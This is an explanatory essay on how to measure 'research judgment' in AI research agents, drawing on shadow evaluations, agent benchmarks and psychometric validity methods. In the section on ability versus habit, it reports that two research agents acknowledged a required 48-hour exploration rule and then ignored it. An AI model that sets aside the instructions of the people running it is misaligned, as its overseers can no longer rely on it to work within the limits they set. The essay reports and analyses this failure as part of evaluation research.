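# Construct validity of research judgment in AI agents

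## What is research judgment in an AI agent?

Research judgment is the ability to decide which research is worth doing, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the results, before anyone knows the right answer. Many researchers call it "research taste". Researchers often need it after a null result, when a test shows no sign of the effect it was designed to find. They can repeat the test, change the method or drop the hypothesis, and the data alone are rarely enough to decide. AI agents now face this decision too. An agent here is a language model together with the software, tools and instructions that let it carry out a project.

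*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) documents one such decision. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a paper that was not yet public, along with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this design a shadow evaluation. The question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its "personas", the stable patterns in its behavior. The agent planned to lead with the positive claim that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviors outside the training. After an early test gave a null result, the agent dropped the claim, used its computing time to show that its negative finding held across models of several sizes, and finished with almost two thirds of its token budget unused.

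Whether that was a mistake depends on why the agent got a null result. David Africa, one of the human authors, reviewed the finished paper and thought that the agent's small, homemade training sets largely explained its failure to produce the harmful behaviors it had tested for, which are hard to produce even under good conditions. If he is right, the tests were weak evidence about the hypothesis, and better data was the natural next step. Neither the agent nor Kirgis and colleagues reran the tests with better data, so this remains an expert's opinion.

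In its reviews, the agent mixed serious problems with many minor ones and treated them all as about equally important. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain this, because the agents in the study repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to patch only one software bug for them. The agent wasn't simply short of knowledge either. It wrote in its final self-review that training a model on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful actions was "close to definitional".

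Luck is harder to separate from judgment, because sound choices sometimes fail and careless ones sometimes succeed. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose small experiments on recent language-processing papers, each with a numerical threshold that the result should pass, and then had other agents attempt all of them. Four proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. However, the three proposals with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth, with a threshold of 8, failed. Counting passes would therefore have penalized one of four nearly identical choices.

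### Competing definitions

Interest in research judgment is older than AI agents. In *You and Your Research*, a talk at Bell Communications Research, Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. Kanke cites the talk in defining taste as judging, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The timing matters because recognizing a good experiment after it has worked is a different and easier skill.

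A much broader usage covers every decision in a project that has no obvious route to a right answer, such as which problem to choose, whether an odd result deserves a week of attention, and which finding a paper should lead with. The null result clearly falls within it. But under this usage almost any failure in research counts as a failure of judgment, so a low score doesn't show what went wrong. Some writers therefore split the ability into a strategic part, choosing the problem, and a tactical part, choosing how to attack it.

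Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Their benchmark of eight machine-learning tasks, *TasteVal*, measures only the last two, because each task comes with a fixed problem. To keep coding skill out of the comparison, they have the model under test describe experiments in words, and a second model, the same for every candidate, writes and runs the code. The score is a ratio of computing time, so a model that reaches a human expert's result with half the computation has, on their definition, twice the expert's experimental taste.

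*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines research judgment as choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. No other definition here includes reading, but there is a good case for including it, since the work a proposal builds on is itself a choice. The definition omits interpreting results because the agents in the benchmark only write proposals and don't carry them out.

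| Definition | What to read | Which problem | Which method or experiment | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any decision with no obvious right answer | if open | yes | yes | yes |
| Kanke | no | yes | yes | no |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, as defined | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, as measured | no | no | yes | yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |

These boundaries change how we judge real agents. In the shadow evaluations, Africa and his counterpart on the second paper both found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first approaches. Under a definition that stops at the proposal, those agents would count as having shown decent judgment. Their problems began when results came in, the stage that two of the definitions leave out.

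Benchmarks cover some columns better than others partly because a single experiment can return its result within hours, while it may take years to learn whether a problem was well chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. Evidence about tactical decisions will therefore accumulate faster than evidence about strategic ones, and a good score on tactical decisions should not be treated as evidence of good strategic judgment without an argument for doing so.

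### Good judgment and shared preference

To score a choice, an evaluator needs a standard for which choices are better, and the most readily available standard is what other researchers prefer. Zhong and colleagues openly use this standard. They give agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, have them write proposals from it, and measure how closely the proposals match what the same communities published in 2026. The score therefore measures whether language models "share" the taste of human researchers, as the paper's subtitle puts it.

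Sharing researchers' taste overlaps with judging research well, since researchers know a good deal about what is likely to work in their own field. But they also follow funding, convenient data and one another, so an agent that had learned only to predict fashions would do well on a measure of agreement with published work. An agent that spotted a neglected direction would get no credit, because there would be no published work to match it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal with no counterpart in the 2026 literature may still be a good direction. Their blinded expert reviewers rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which is some support for treating agreement as a sign of quality, though experts may well share their field's preferences.

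The same worry applies to the shadow evaluations. The graders had spent months on one approach to the question, and Kirgis and colleagues list a preference for that approach among the possible biases. There is a small trace of this preference in the Personas review, where Africa wrote, in an aside he marked as unfit for the formal review, that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". That may be a fair criticism of the agent's judgment, but one would also expect to hear it about a good paper with different aims.

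Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the problem for experiments by scoring against realized outcomes, meaning the results that the chosen experiments produced. Nobody's opinion of an experiment enters the score. But the designers still relied on their own opinion to decide which eight problems were worth solving and what number would count as progress on them.

### What an agent can do and what it usually does

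People may not regularly use the skills they have. The gap between ability and habit is wider for AI agents, because the same model behaves differently under different software and instructions, and an evaluator sees only one combination of these at a time.

In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues noticed that their agents settled on an approach too early. For the main runs, they required agents to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, unless a subagent (a second copy of the model, working on a delegated task) rated the exploration as sufficient. The Personas agent budgeted 42 hours and planned to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and ended its exploration after five hours. Both main agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run and later ignored them.

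The agent may have been unable to tell how much exploration the question needed. Or it may have been able to, but the instruction lost its effect as the software compressed the record of earlier work to make room for new text. The log is consistent with both explanations. Before the runs, the researchers asked twelve collaborators whether better software could fix a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, one said no and eight said maybe.

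A rerun of the study's other project, on detecting when a model for tabular data has begun to fail, provides a partial check. It used a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) in its maker's own software, Codex, and a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. The first agent had left more than half of its money unspent, while the new one used all $3,000 in just over two days. Both ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. Because this weakness appeared in both setups and the underspending did not, the weakness is more likely to reflect a real limit in current models. However, this is only one rerun, and it changed the model and the software together.

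Kanke ran each of six models both as a single researcher and as a small team of copies that drafted, criticized and selected proposals. Three models judged the executed experiments. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also checked the proposals for novelty and were among the six models under study. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller models, averaged 0.71 sound, valuable and new experiments out of five alone and 2.00 as a team. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3.33 alone and 3.14 as a team. Averaged over all six models, the teams' proposals were not measurably better, and with only seven source papers, the figures for any single model are rough. Even so, a description of GPT-6 Luna's judgment is incomplete unless it includes how the model was set up to work.

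Whether an evaluator should care about an agent's best performance or its usual performance depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know how soon agents could speed up AI research needs the best performance an agent can reach with a good set-up. A laboratory deciding whether to let an agent use a week's computing budget unsupervised needs to know what the agent usually does.

### Constructs and indicators

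Psychologists have terms for measuring things they cannot observe directly, and these terms fit research judgment well. A *construct* is a property that people infer from several observable signs. Physical fitness is a construct because a doctor cannot observe it directly and infers it from signs such as resting pulse or the time a patient takes to run a mile. A sign that has been given a score is an *indicator*.

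*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If a nurse takes ten people's pulses on two mornings and the differences between people stay much the same, the readings are reliable. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. A reliable score can lack construct validity. For example, beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse, so a patient who takes them will have a consistently low reading that reflects the drug.

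Research judgment is a construct in this sense, and the coding skill of an agent, the quality of its software or a feel for fashionable topics could each play the part of the drug. Evaluators rely on four kinds of indicator:

- Expert ratings are grades that researchers give to a proposal or a finished piece of work.
- A forced-choice score is how often an agent, made to pick among given options, picks the one the evaluator counts as better.
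- Process metrics come from what an agent does during a project, such as how soon it drops a failing approach.
- Final outcomes are the results that the work achieves, such as the accuracy of the model an agent ends up training.

### One set of failures, several names

Kirgis and colleagues released the logs and reviews from their runs, and both papers were clear rejections. The researchers still disagree among themselves about which construct the failures belong to.

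One reading is that the agents had poor judgment, because they could not tell an adequate test from an inadequate one and presented weak negative results as findings. A second is that they lacked creativity. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, so they had ample warning that the work was weak. On this reading, they added caveats and narrowed their claims because they could not devise a stronger test. Their good opening hypotheses are evidence against a general lack of ideas, but they may still have lacked ideas under pressure. A third reading is that they committed too early, which the paper calls "epistemic lock-in". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. A fourth is that they made plain errors of logic. The agent on the tabular-data project tried a few signals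 from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "proof by example".

The paper classifies the failure to respond to criticism under "creative problem solving" because that term describes what the task required, while terms such as "lock-in" describe a mechanism inside the agent. It attributes the disagreement to a lack of consensus about what the constructs mean.

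These readings lead to different predictions. If a stuck agent were given a list of stronger tests, it should recover if it had only been short of ideas, but an agent with poor judgment would still choose badly from the list. If the problem was premature commitment, it should disappear when the agent is restarted without any memory of its early conclusions. The shadow evaluations included neither comparison. The human authors had agreed not to hint at promising paths, and the agents rarely used their option to start afresh through subagents with no memory of the failed attempts. Before the runs, seven of the twelve collaborators forecast that any failure would come from "creativity & judgment", but the survey counts this as a single answer, so the forecasts cannot separate the readings either.

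## What would show that several scores measure one trait?

Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of anxiety, intelligence and personality. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. The familiar check was to compare test scores with a criterion, which is an outcome or verdict used to check them. An employer can compare applicants' scores on a block-moving test with their later output, and if the two agree, he doesn't need to know what the test measures. But nobody had a fully trusted criterion for something like anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, described how to check a score without one.

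Cronbach and Meehl's "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the psychologist has no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test. The same is true of expert ratings of research. If a reviewer and a forced-choice score disagree about an agent, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

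### The nomological network

Without a criterion, an evaluator has to rely on theory. A *nomological network* is the set of laws, exact or statistical, that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observations. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, so psychologists will know precisely what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it.

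A first sketch of research judgment might include three predictions. An agent with better judgment should get further on the same computing budget. It should also drop failing approaches sooner, without dropping sound ones after a single bad test. Better prose in its proposals should not raise its judgment score. If one of these predictions fails, something is wrong with either the score or the sketch.

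Predictions that two things will be unrelated matter as much as predictions that they will go together. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking. The correlations with social class and career aims are close to zero. If the test measured ambition, its scores should have correlated with both, so anxiety becomes the better explanation.

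Experiments can test the network too. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning, but if both improve, it may still be a good one. Evaluators could run the same check by training an agent on forced choices between research proposals and seeing whether its own projects improve.

A failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. Cronbach and Meehl call choosing among them a gamble about where to put effort. The agent in the Personas project faced much the same choice after its null result, so validating a measure of research judgment itself takes some research judgment. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl add that an investigator who changes the theory to fit the results must test the new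 version on fresh data.

A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People once judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later found a theory that explained why. Expert opinion could likewise provide the first support for a new score of research judgment, but the score would need to show regularities of its own before anyone should prefer it to the experts.

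### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a practical way to check part of such a network. They observed that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. An expert's rating of how well an agent chooses problems depends on the agent's choices, but also on the expert's leniency and liking for clear prose. Variation that comes from the method is called *method variance*. Researchers can't separate it from variation in the trait using only one method, so Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and the correlation between every pair of scores.

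Suppose evaluators score a large group of agents on two traits, choosing problems and interpreting results. They measure each trait by expert rating and by forced choice. The numbers below are invented, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| | Choosing, rating | Interpreting, rating | Choosing, forced choice | Interpreting, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Interpreting, rating | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
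| Choosing, forced choice | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Interpreting, forced choice | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.75) |

An evaluator would read the matrix in this order:

1. Find the pairs with the same trait and different methods, here 0.60 and 0.55. They should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This agreement is *convergent validity*.
2. Compare them with the pairs that share neither trait nor method, here 0.20 and 0.25. The same-trait correlations should be higher.
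3. Compare them with the pairs that share only a method, here 0.35 and 0.30. The same-trait correlations should be higher again, because otherwise the method may be doing more than the trait to produce the scores.
4. Check that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. This takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

The last three steps concern *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that a score differs from measures of other constructs. This matrix passes every step that can be checked with two traits, which supports the interpretation that the scores measure two related but distinct skills.

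Now suppose that the same study had produced these correlations instead:

| | Choosing, rating | Interpreting, rating | Choosing, forced choice | Interpreting, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Interpreting, rating | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Choosing, forced choice | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Interpreting, forced choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | (0.75) |

The largest correlations, 0.70 and 0.60, are between different traits measured the same way. Correlations between measures of the same trait taken in different ways are only 0.25 and 0.20, hardly above those between scores that share neither trait nor method. An evaluator with only the expert ratings might conclude from the 0.70 that choosing and interpreting are a single skill. The full matrix suggests that the experts formed one overall impression of each agent and based all their ratings on it.

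Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can be large. In 1920, Edward Thorndike complained that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Campbell and Fiske also discuss Mayo's study of 166 people, which compared peers' ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, while the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. The ratings of intelligence had a seemingly respectable correlation of 0.46 with measured intelligence, but they correlated just as strongly with measured effort.

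The methods also have to be independent. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between measures of a trait as ranging from reliability, when the methods are very similar, to validity, when they are very different. By that standard, the agreement between expert reviewers and the later literature in *IdeaTaste* is only weak evidence of convergence, because both come from the same research communities.

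Such a matrix also needs more agents than evaluators usually have. With 12 independent agents, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, which covers nearly every value in both tables. With 100 independent agents, the interval narrows to about 0.46 to 0.71. For language models the interval would be wider, because several models from one company are not independent cases.

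### When everything agrees

If research judgment were a single trait, all six correlations among the four scores (two kinds of skill, each measured by two methods) would be high. But general ability would produce the same pattern, and so would a bias that both methods share, such as giving higher scores to longer answers.

Campbell and Fiske report a case of this ambiguity. A test of mechanical and electrical knowledge used verbal and pictorial questions, and even the scores that shared neither subject nor format correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the question format for about 21.5% and the subject for about 11.5%. The general factor might have been experience in industrial workshops, but it might equally have been motivation or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude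 that nobody could interpret it without adding more varied traits and methods.

For research judgment, the obvious traits to add to the matrix are coding skill and general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the common factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often stand in for model size, which makes these additions especially important. Statistical methods can try to separate general ability from judgment only if researchers have measured both. Even if the methods succeed, they show only that judgment differs from the traits in the matrix, and the scores could still reflect a trait that nobody thought to include.

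Cronbach and Meehl doubted that such evidence would yield one exact figure for validity, but they showed how to set limits. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

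### Correcting for unreliability

Random error usually makes correlations look weaker than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904):

true r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two scores have an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.30 divided by the square root of 0.40 × 0.60, or about 0.61. A relationship that looked weak may therefore be fairly strong. The formula met considerable opposition, and Spearman (1910) defended it by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well people measured two things as on the things themselves.

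The correction is least dependable when reliabilities are low, which is when evaluators need it most. If the reliabilities in the example had been 0.25 and 0.35, the same observed correlation of 0.30 would have been corrected to 1.01, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated this problem with realistic values for tests of inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them were above 1.

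Psychologists disagree about whether inhibition is one ability or several, which makes it a useful comparison for research judgment. Across twelve published studies, the correlation between two of the best-known inhibition tasks ranged from -0.05 to 0.23. Some researchers took such results to mean that the tasks depend on different abilities. But when Rouder and colleagues analyzed 24 tasks, they found that the noise from one trial to the next was about eight times as large as the differences between people, which could hide a strong relationship. They also tried more sophisticated statistical models, but these couldn't settle the question.

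The bias depends on the number of trials per person, so adding participants would have made the biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. For agents, a trial corresponds to a task or a repeated run. An evaluator who tests fifty agents on two tasks each may therefore be very confident in a correlation that is far too low. It is practical to repeat forced choices hundreds of times, but not full projects like those in the shadow evaluations.

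Evaluators who lack a reliability estimate may be tempted to use one from other studies. In research on intelligence tests and job performance, Schmidt and Hunter had reliability figures for only some of the studies they combined, and they used these to estimate a reliability of 0.60 for measures of job performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports that some industrial psychologists were skeptical of that figure. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 in one of the two measures raises the correlation by 29%, while correcting for 0.80 raises it by 12%.

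The formula can also indicate a relationship where none exists. It holds when the errors in the two scores are independent, but many modern measurements have errors in common, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) point out in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. Suppose that one AI judge grades two unrelated skills and favors the same writing style in both. Real differences in skill account for 50% of the variation in each score, the judge's preference for that style for 30%, and separate errors for the remaining 20%. The observed correlation will be 0.30. Because each score has a reliability of 0.50, the formula raises this to 0.60, although the true correlation is zero.

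Even an accurate correction doesn't make a score more useful. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* takes this point from a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky. A laboratory that picks agents with a noisy test benefits only from the observed correlation of 0.30, not the corrected 0.61. Muchinsky also held that the correction can be used to tell whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or from a real lack of relationship. The inhibition results suggest that this is true only when the measures are already reasonably reliable.

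### Ratings that follow the exercise

Companies sometimes select managers through an assessment centre, where candidates do several exercises, such as a group discussion and a role-play, while trained assessors rate qualities such as leadership and planning. A candidate's leadership ratings should agree across exercises. Sackett and Dreher reported in 1982 that ratings clustered more by exercise than by quality. Leadership scores in the group discussion, for example, correlated more strongly with planning scores in the same discussion than with leadership scores in another exercise. Later reanalyses of such data disagreed about how much the qualities contribute to the ratings compared with the exercises.

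The matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected include an earlier example. Observers rated 125 people on popularity and expansiveness (how much they seemed to like others), first in a group interaction and again in a role-play. Within the group interaction, the two ratings correlated at 0.84, but popularity ratings correlated at only 0.66 across the two situations. The same observers rated both qualities in a single task, which probably made the ratings more alike.

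Defenders of assessment centres later argued that such clusters need not be errors. Someone may lead well in a meeting and badly in a one-to-one conversation, and if so, accurate ratings should differ between exercises. Campbell and Fiske had already written that when two methods disagree, both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing that appears in every situation.

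Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, build this idea into an updated version of the matrix, which treats the second dimension as potentially meaningful in its own right. Their example uses data on 18,047 students' interest, enjoyment and achievement, among other things, in five school subjects. A student can be more interested in physics than in biology, so a difference between the two scores need not be an error in the questionnaire. They also use several indicators for each combination, which lets them remove measurement error before they compare correlations, and they add formal tests of Campbell and Fiske's rules. This approach needs far more data than a few dozen language models can supply.

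For research agents, a project is the equivalent of an exercise. If an agent's scores for choosing experiments and interpreting results are similar within each project but vary between projects, its judgment may depend on the topic, or each reviewer may have based both scores on a single impression of the paper. The shadow evaluations can't distinguish these explanations, because different people graded the two projects. A better design would have each reviewer grade only one skill across several projects.

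### Does the trait have to exist?

All of these methods check for an expected pattern of correlations, which some philosophers and psychologists think is the wrong thing to check. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For example, newer models tend to do better on many tests, so a model's release date would probably correlate with expert ratings, forced choices and project results. But the date doesn't measure judgment, because an agent's judgment has no effect on when its maker released it.

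*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that this standard is too demanding for language-model research. Researchers can sometimes trace a narrow behavior, such as adding numbers, to particular components of a model, but they have no comparable evidence for broad abilities such as reasoning. Research judgment is at least as broad. It may depend on the agent's software as well as the model, so it isn't clear where to look for it.

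The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane avoid the question of whether a trait exists by treating validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Each use of a score therefore needs its own evidence, since a forced-choice score could be valid for deciding which of ten proposed experiments an agent should run first but invalid for deciding whether the agent should set a laboratory's agenda.

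This is sensible advice for anyone who has to act on a score, but, as Freiesleben argues, following it doesn't establish what the score measures. He notes that Kane also thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Critics also complain that Messick and Kane broaden validity to include the ethics and consequences of testing, which makes it hard to tell when anyone has established validity.

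The network is the most useful of these accounts for deciding whether several scores measure one trait. Borsboom's objection is still a good reason for evaluators to run experiments as well as collect correlations. They could try to change an agent's judgment while holding its coding skill and software fixed, then check whether all the supposed indicators change together. The indicators need not change together if judgment is only a label for a sum of separate skills. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* takes a small step toward such an experiment by using the same coding model for every candidate.

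### How benchmark designers check validity

Designers of language-model benchmarks check much less than these methods require. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of realistic tasks. About 35% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for a similar ability, which is the minimum needed to show convergence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

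Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which makes the review's own findings less reliable. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe the newer benchmarks of research judgment.

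Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used nomological networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Freiesleben wants benchmark designers to draw up the network before writing tasks. For reasoning, he suggests starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities with three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. A designer would then know which tasks a reasoning benchmark should cover and which other capabilities its scores should correlate with. Freiesleben accepts that the structure may be different in language models, but he argues that a human theory keeps the word "reasoning" close to what readers take it to mean.

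He also thinks networks may work better for language models than they have for people, because researchers can easily give the same model many more tests. That is true of short tests such as forced choices, but much less true of research projects that take days and need an expert to grade them. Those projects come closest to testing what people want to know about an agent's judgment.

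## How can a choice be scored when the alternatives were never tried?

A researcher who picks one direction (a question, hypothesis or approach to pursue) learns how it went, but rarely how the alternatives would have gone. Nobody knows, for example, what the agent in the Personas project gave up by moving on after its null result.

Suppose that each direction d has a value V(d). The score an evaluator would like is the *regret* of a choice, which is the gap between the best available direction and the chosen one:

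regret = max V(d) − V(chosen)

A regret of zero means no available direction was better. The formula requires the value of every direction, but an ordinary project reveals only V(chosen), which is also affected by luck. Regret in *expected* value therefore comes closer to measuring judgment. A direction's expected value is what it was worth on average, given what the agent could have known when it chose. Nobody observes expected values directly, even for the chosen direction.

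### Why results are weak evidence about choices

Suppose one agent picks directions that succeed 30% of the time, another picks directions that succeed 20% of the time, and each gets one project. The better agent succeeds while the worse one fails in 24% of cases (0.30 × 0.80), and the reverse happens in 14% (0.20 × 0.70). They tie in the remaining 62%, mostly because both fail.

If an evaluator starts with no idea which agent is better, one success raises the chance that the agent is the better one from 50% to only 60%. A failure is even less informative, raising the chance that the agent is the worse one from 50% to 53%. After ten projects each, the better agent is ahead about 60% of the time and behind about 22% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 290 projects per agent. At $3,000 per project, the budget in the shadow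 evaluations, the model usage would cost almost $900,000 per agent.

People still let a single result affect how they judge a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and -0.05 when told that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

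The students might have suspected that physicians knew more than the descriptions said. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 students rate decisions about monetary gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision maker could know nothing beyond the stated odds. On a scale from -30 to 30, the students rated the decision to gamble 9.9 points higher when the gamble won. The outcome of the rejected option also affected their ratings. When a man took a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Luck can therefore still bias evaluators who learn how the alternatives turned out.

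Another experiment resembles research more closely, because the decision-maker could learn from a first result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate pick card decks on their behalf, with a red card winning $20 for both. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was a better decision after a losing card than after a winning one, because a loss suggested that the unknown deck held few red cards. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

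The medical experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. With AI agents, there is often less need to rely on outcomes, because the logs record much of what an agent had seen. Evaluators can ask reviewers to grade a choice using the log up to that point, with the results hidden.

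### Four substitutes for the missing values

An evaluator has to decide what V(d) includes before looking for a substitute for it. Besides producing an immediate result, a direction may prove useful years later, make new projects possible or teach people something by failing.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed pilot study can be worth. Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that costs 4 units and has a 50% chance of returning 10. Starting at once gains 1 unit on average, since half of 10 is 5 and the cost is 4. Now suppose a pilot study of negligible cost would reveal whether the project will work. The laboratory would spend the 4 units only when the project was going to return 10, so its average gain would rise to 3. The extra 2 units come entirely from the cases in which the pilot fails and the laboratory saves its money. A benchmark that rewards only positive results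 would credit the pilot only in the cases where the laboratory would have made the same choice without it.

The four common substitutes capture different parts of this value:

| Substitute | Immediate result | Lessons from failure | Options opened | Delayed value | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every option | yes | partly | no | no | cheap experiments |
| Use a fixed score | yes, as one number | within the run | within the run | no | problems with a quick, agreed measure |
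| Wait for later papers | partly | rarely | partly | partly | topics that others went on to study |
| Ask experts | as a forecast | as a forecast | as a forecast | as a forecast | topics that experts know well |

The most direct approach is to run every option, as Kanke did with the experiments that agents proposed in *rTaste*. This gives results for the options an agent ranked last as well as first, and reviewers can look for lessons in the failures. But each option takes more compute, so each experiment had to finish within 45 minutes on one GPU. Evaluators also learn nothing about the later projects an experiment might have led to unless they run those too.

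The maximum in the regret formula covers only the options on the list. An agent that proposes five poor experiments and correctly picks the least poor one has zero regret. Running each option only once can instead overstate regret, because luck makes some choices look worse than they were. If five directions each have an independent 30% chance of success, no choice among them is better than another, but 53% of the time the chosen direction will fail and at least one of the others will succeed.

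Evaluators who can't run every option could run each agent's first choice and one other option picked at random. Over many projects, the average difference between the two would show how much better the agent's first choices are than its other options, but not the regret of any single choice.

When a task has a fixed score, a research direction is worth whatever it adds to that score. Jaffe and Sherburn take this approach in *TasteVal*, using the best attempt by a human expert in place of the unknown maximum. A model can beat that attempt and still be far from the best possible choice. Most of the tasks have a theoretical limit on the score, though, such as the lowest error the data allow, and this bounds how much better another choice could have been. A failed experiment counts if it leads to a better one before the budget runs out, but a lesson that would help only other projects does not.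 An expert must also be able to make substantial progress on each task within 40 hours of computing on one GPU, which rules out research that needs years of work or a large cluster.

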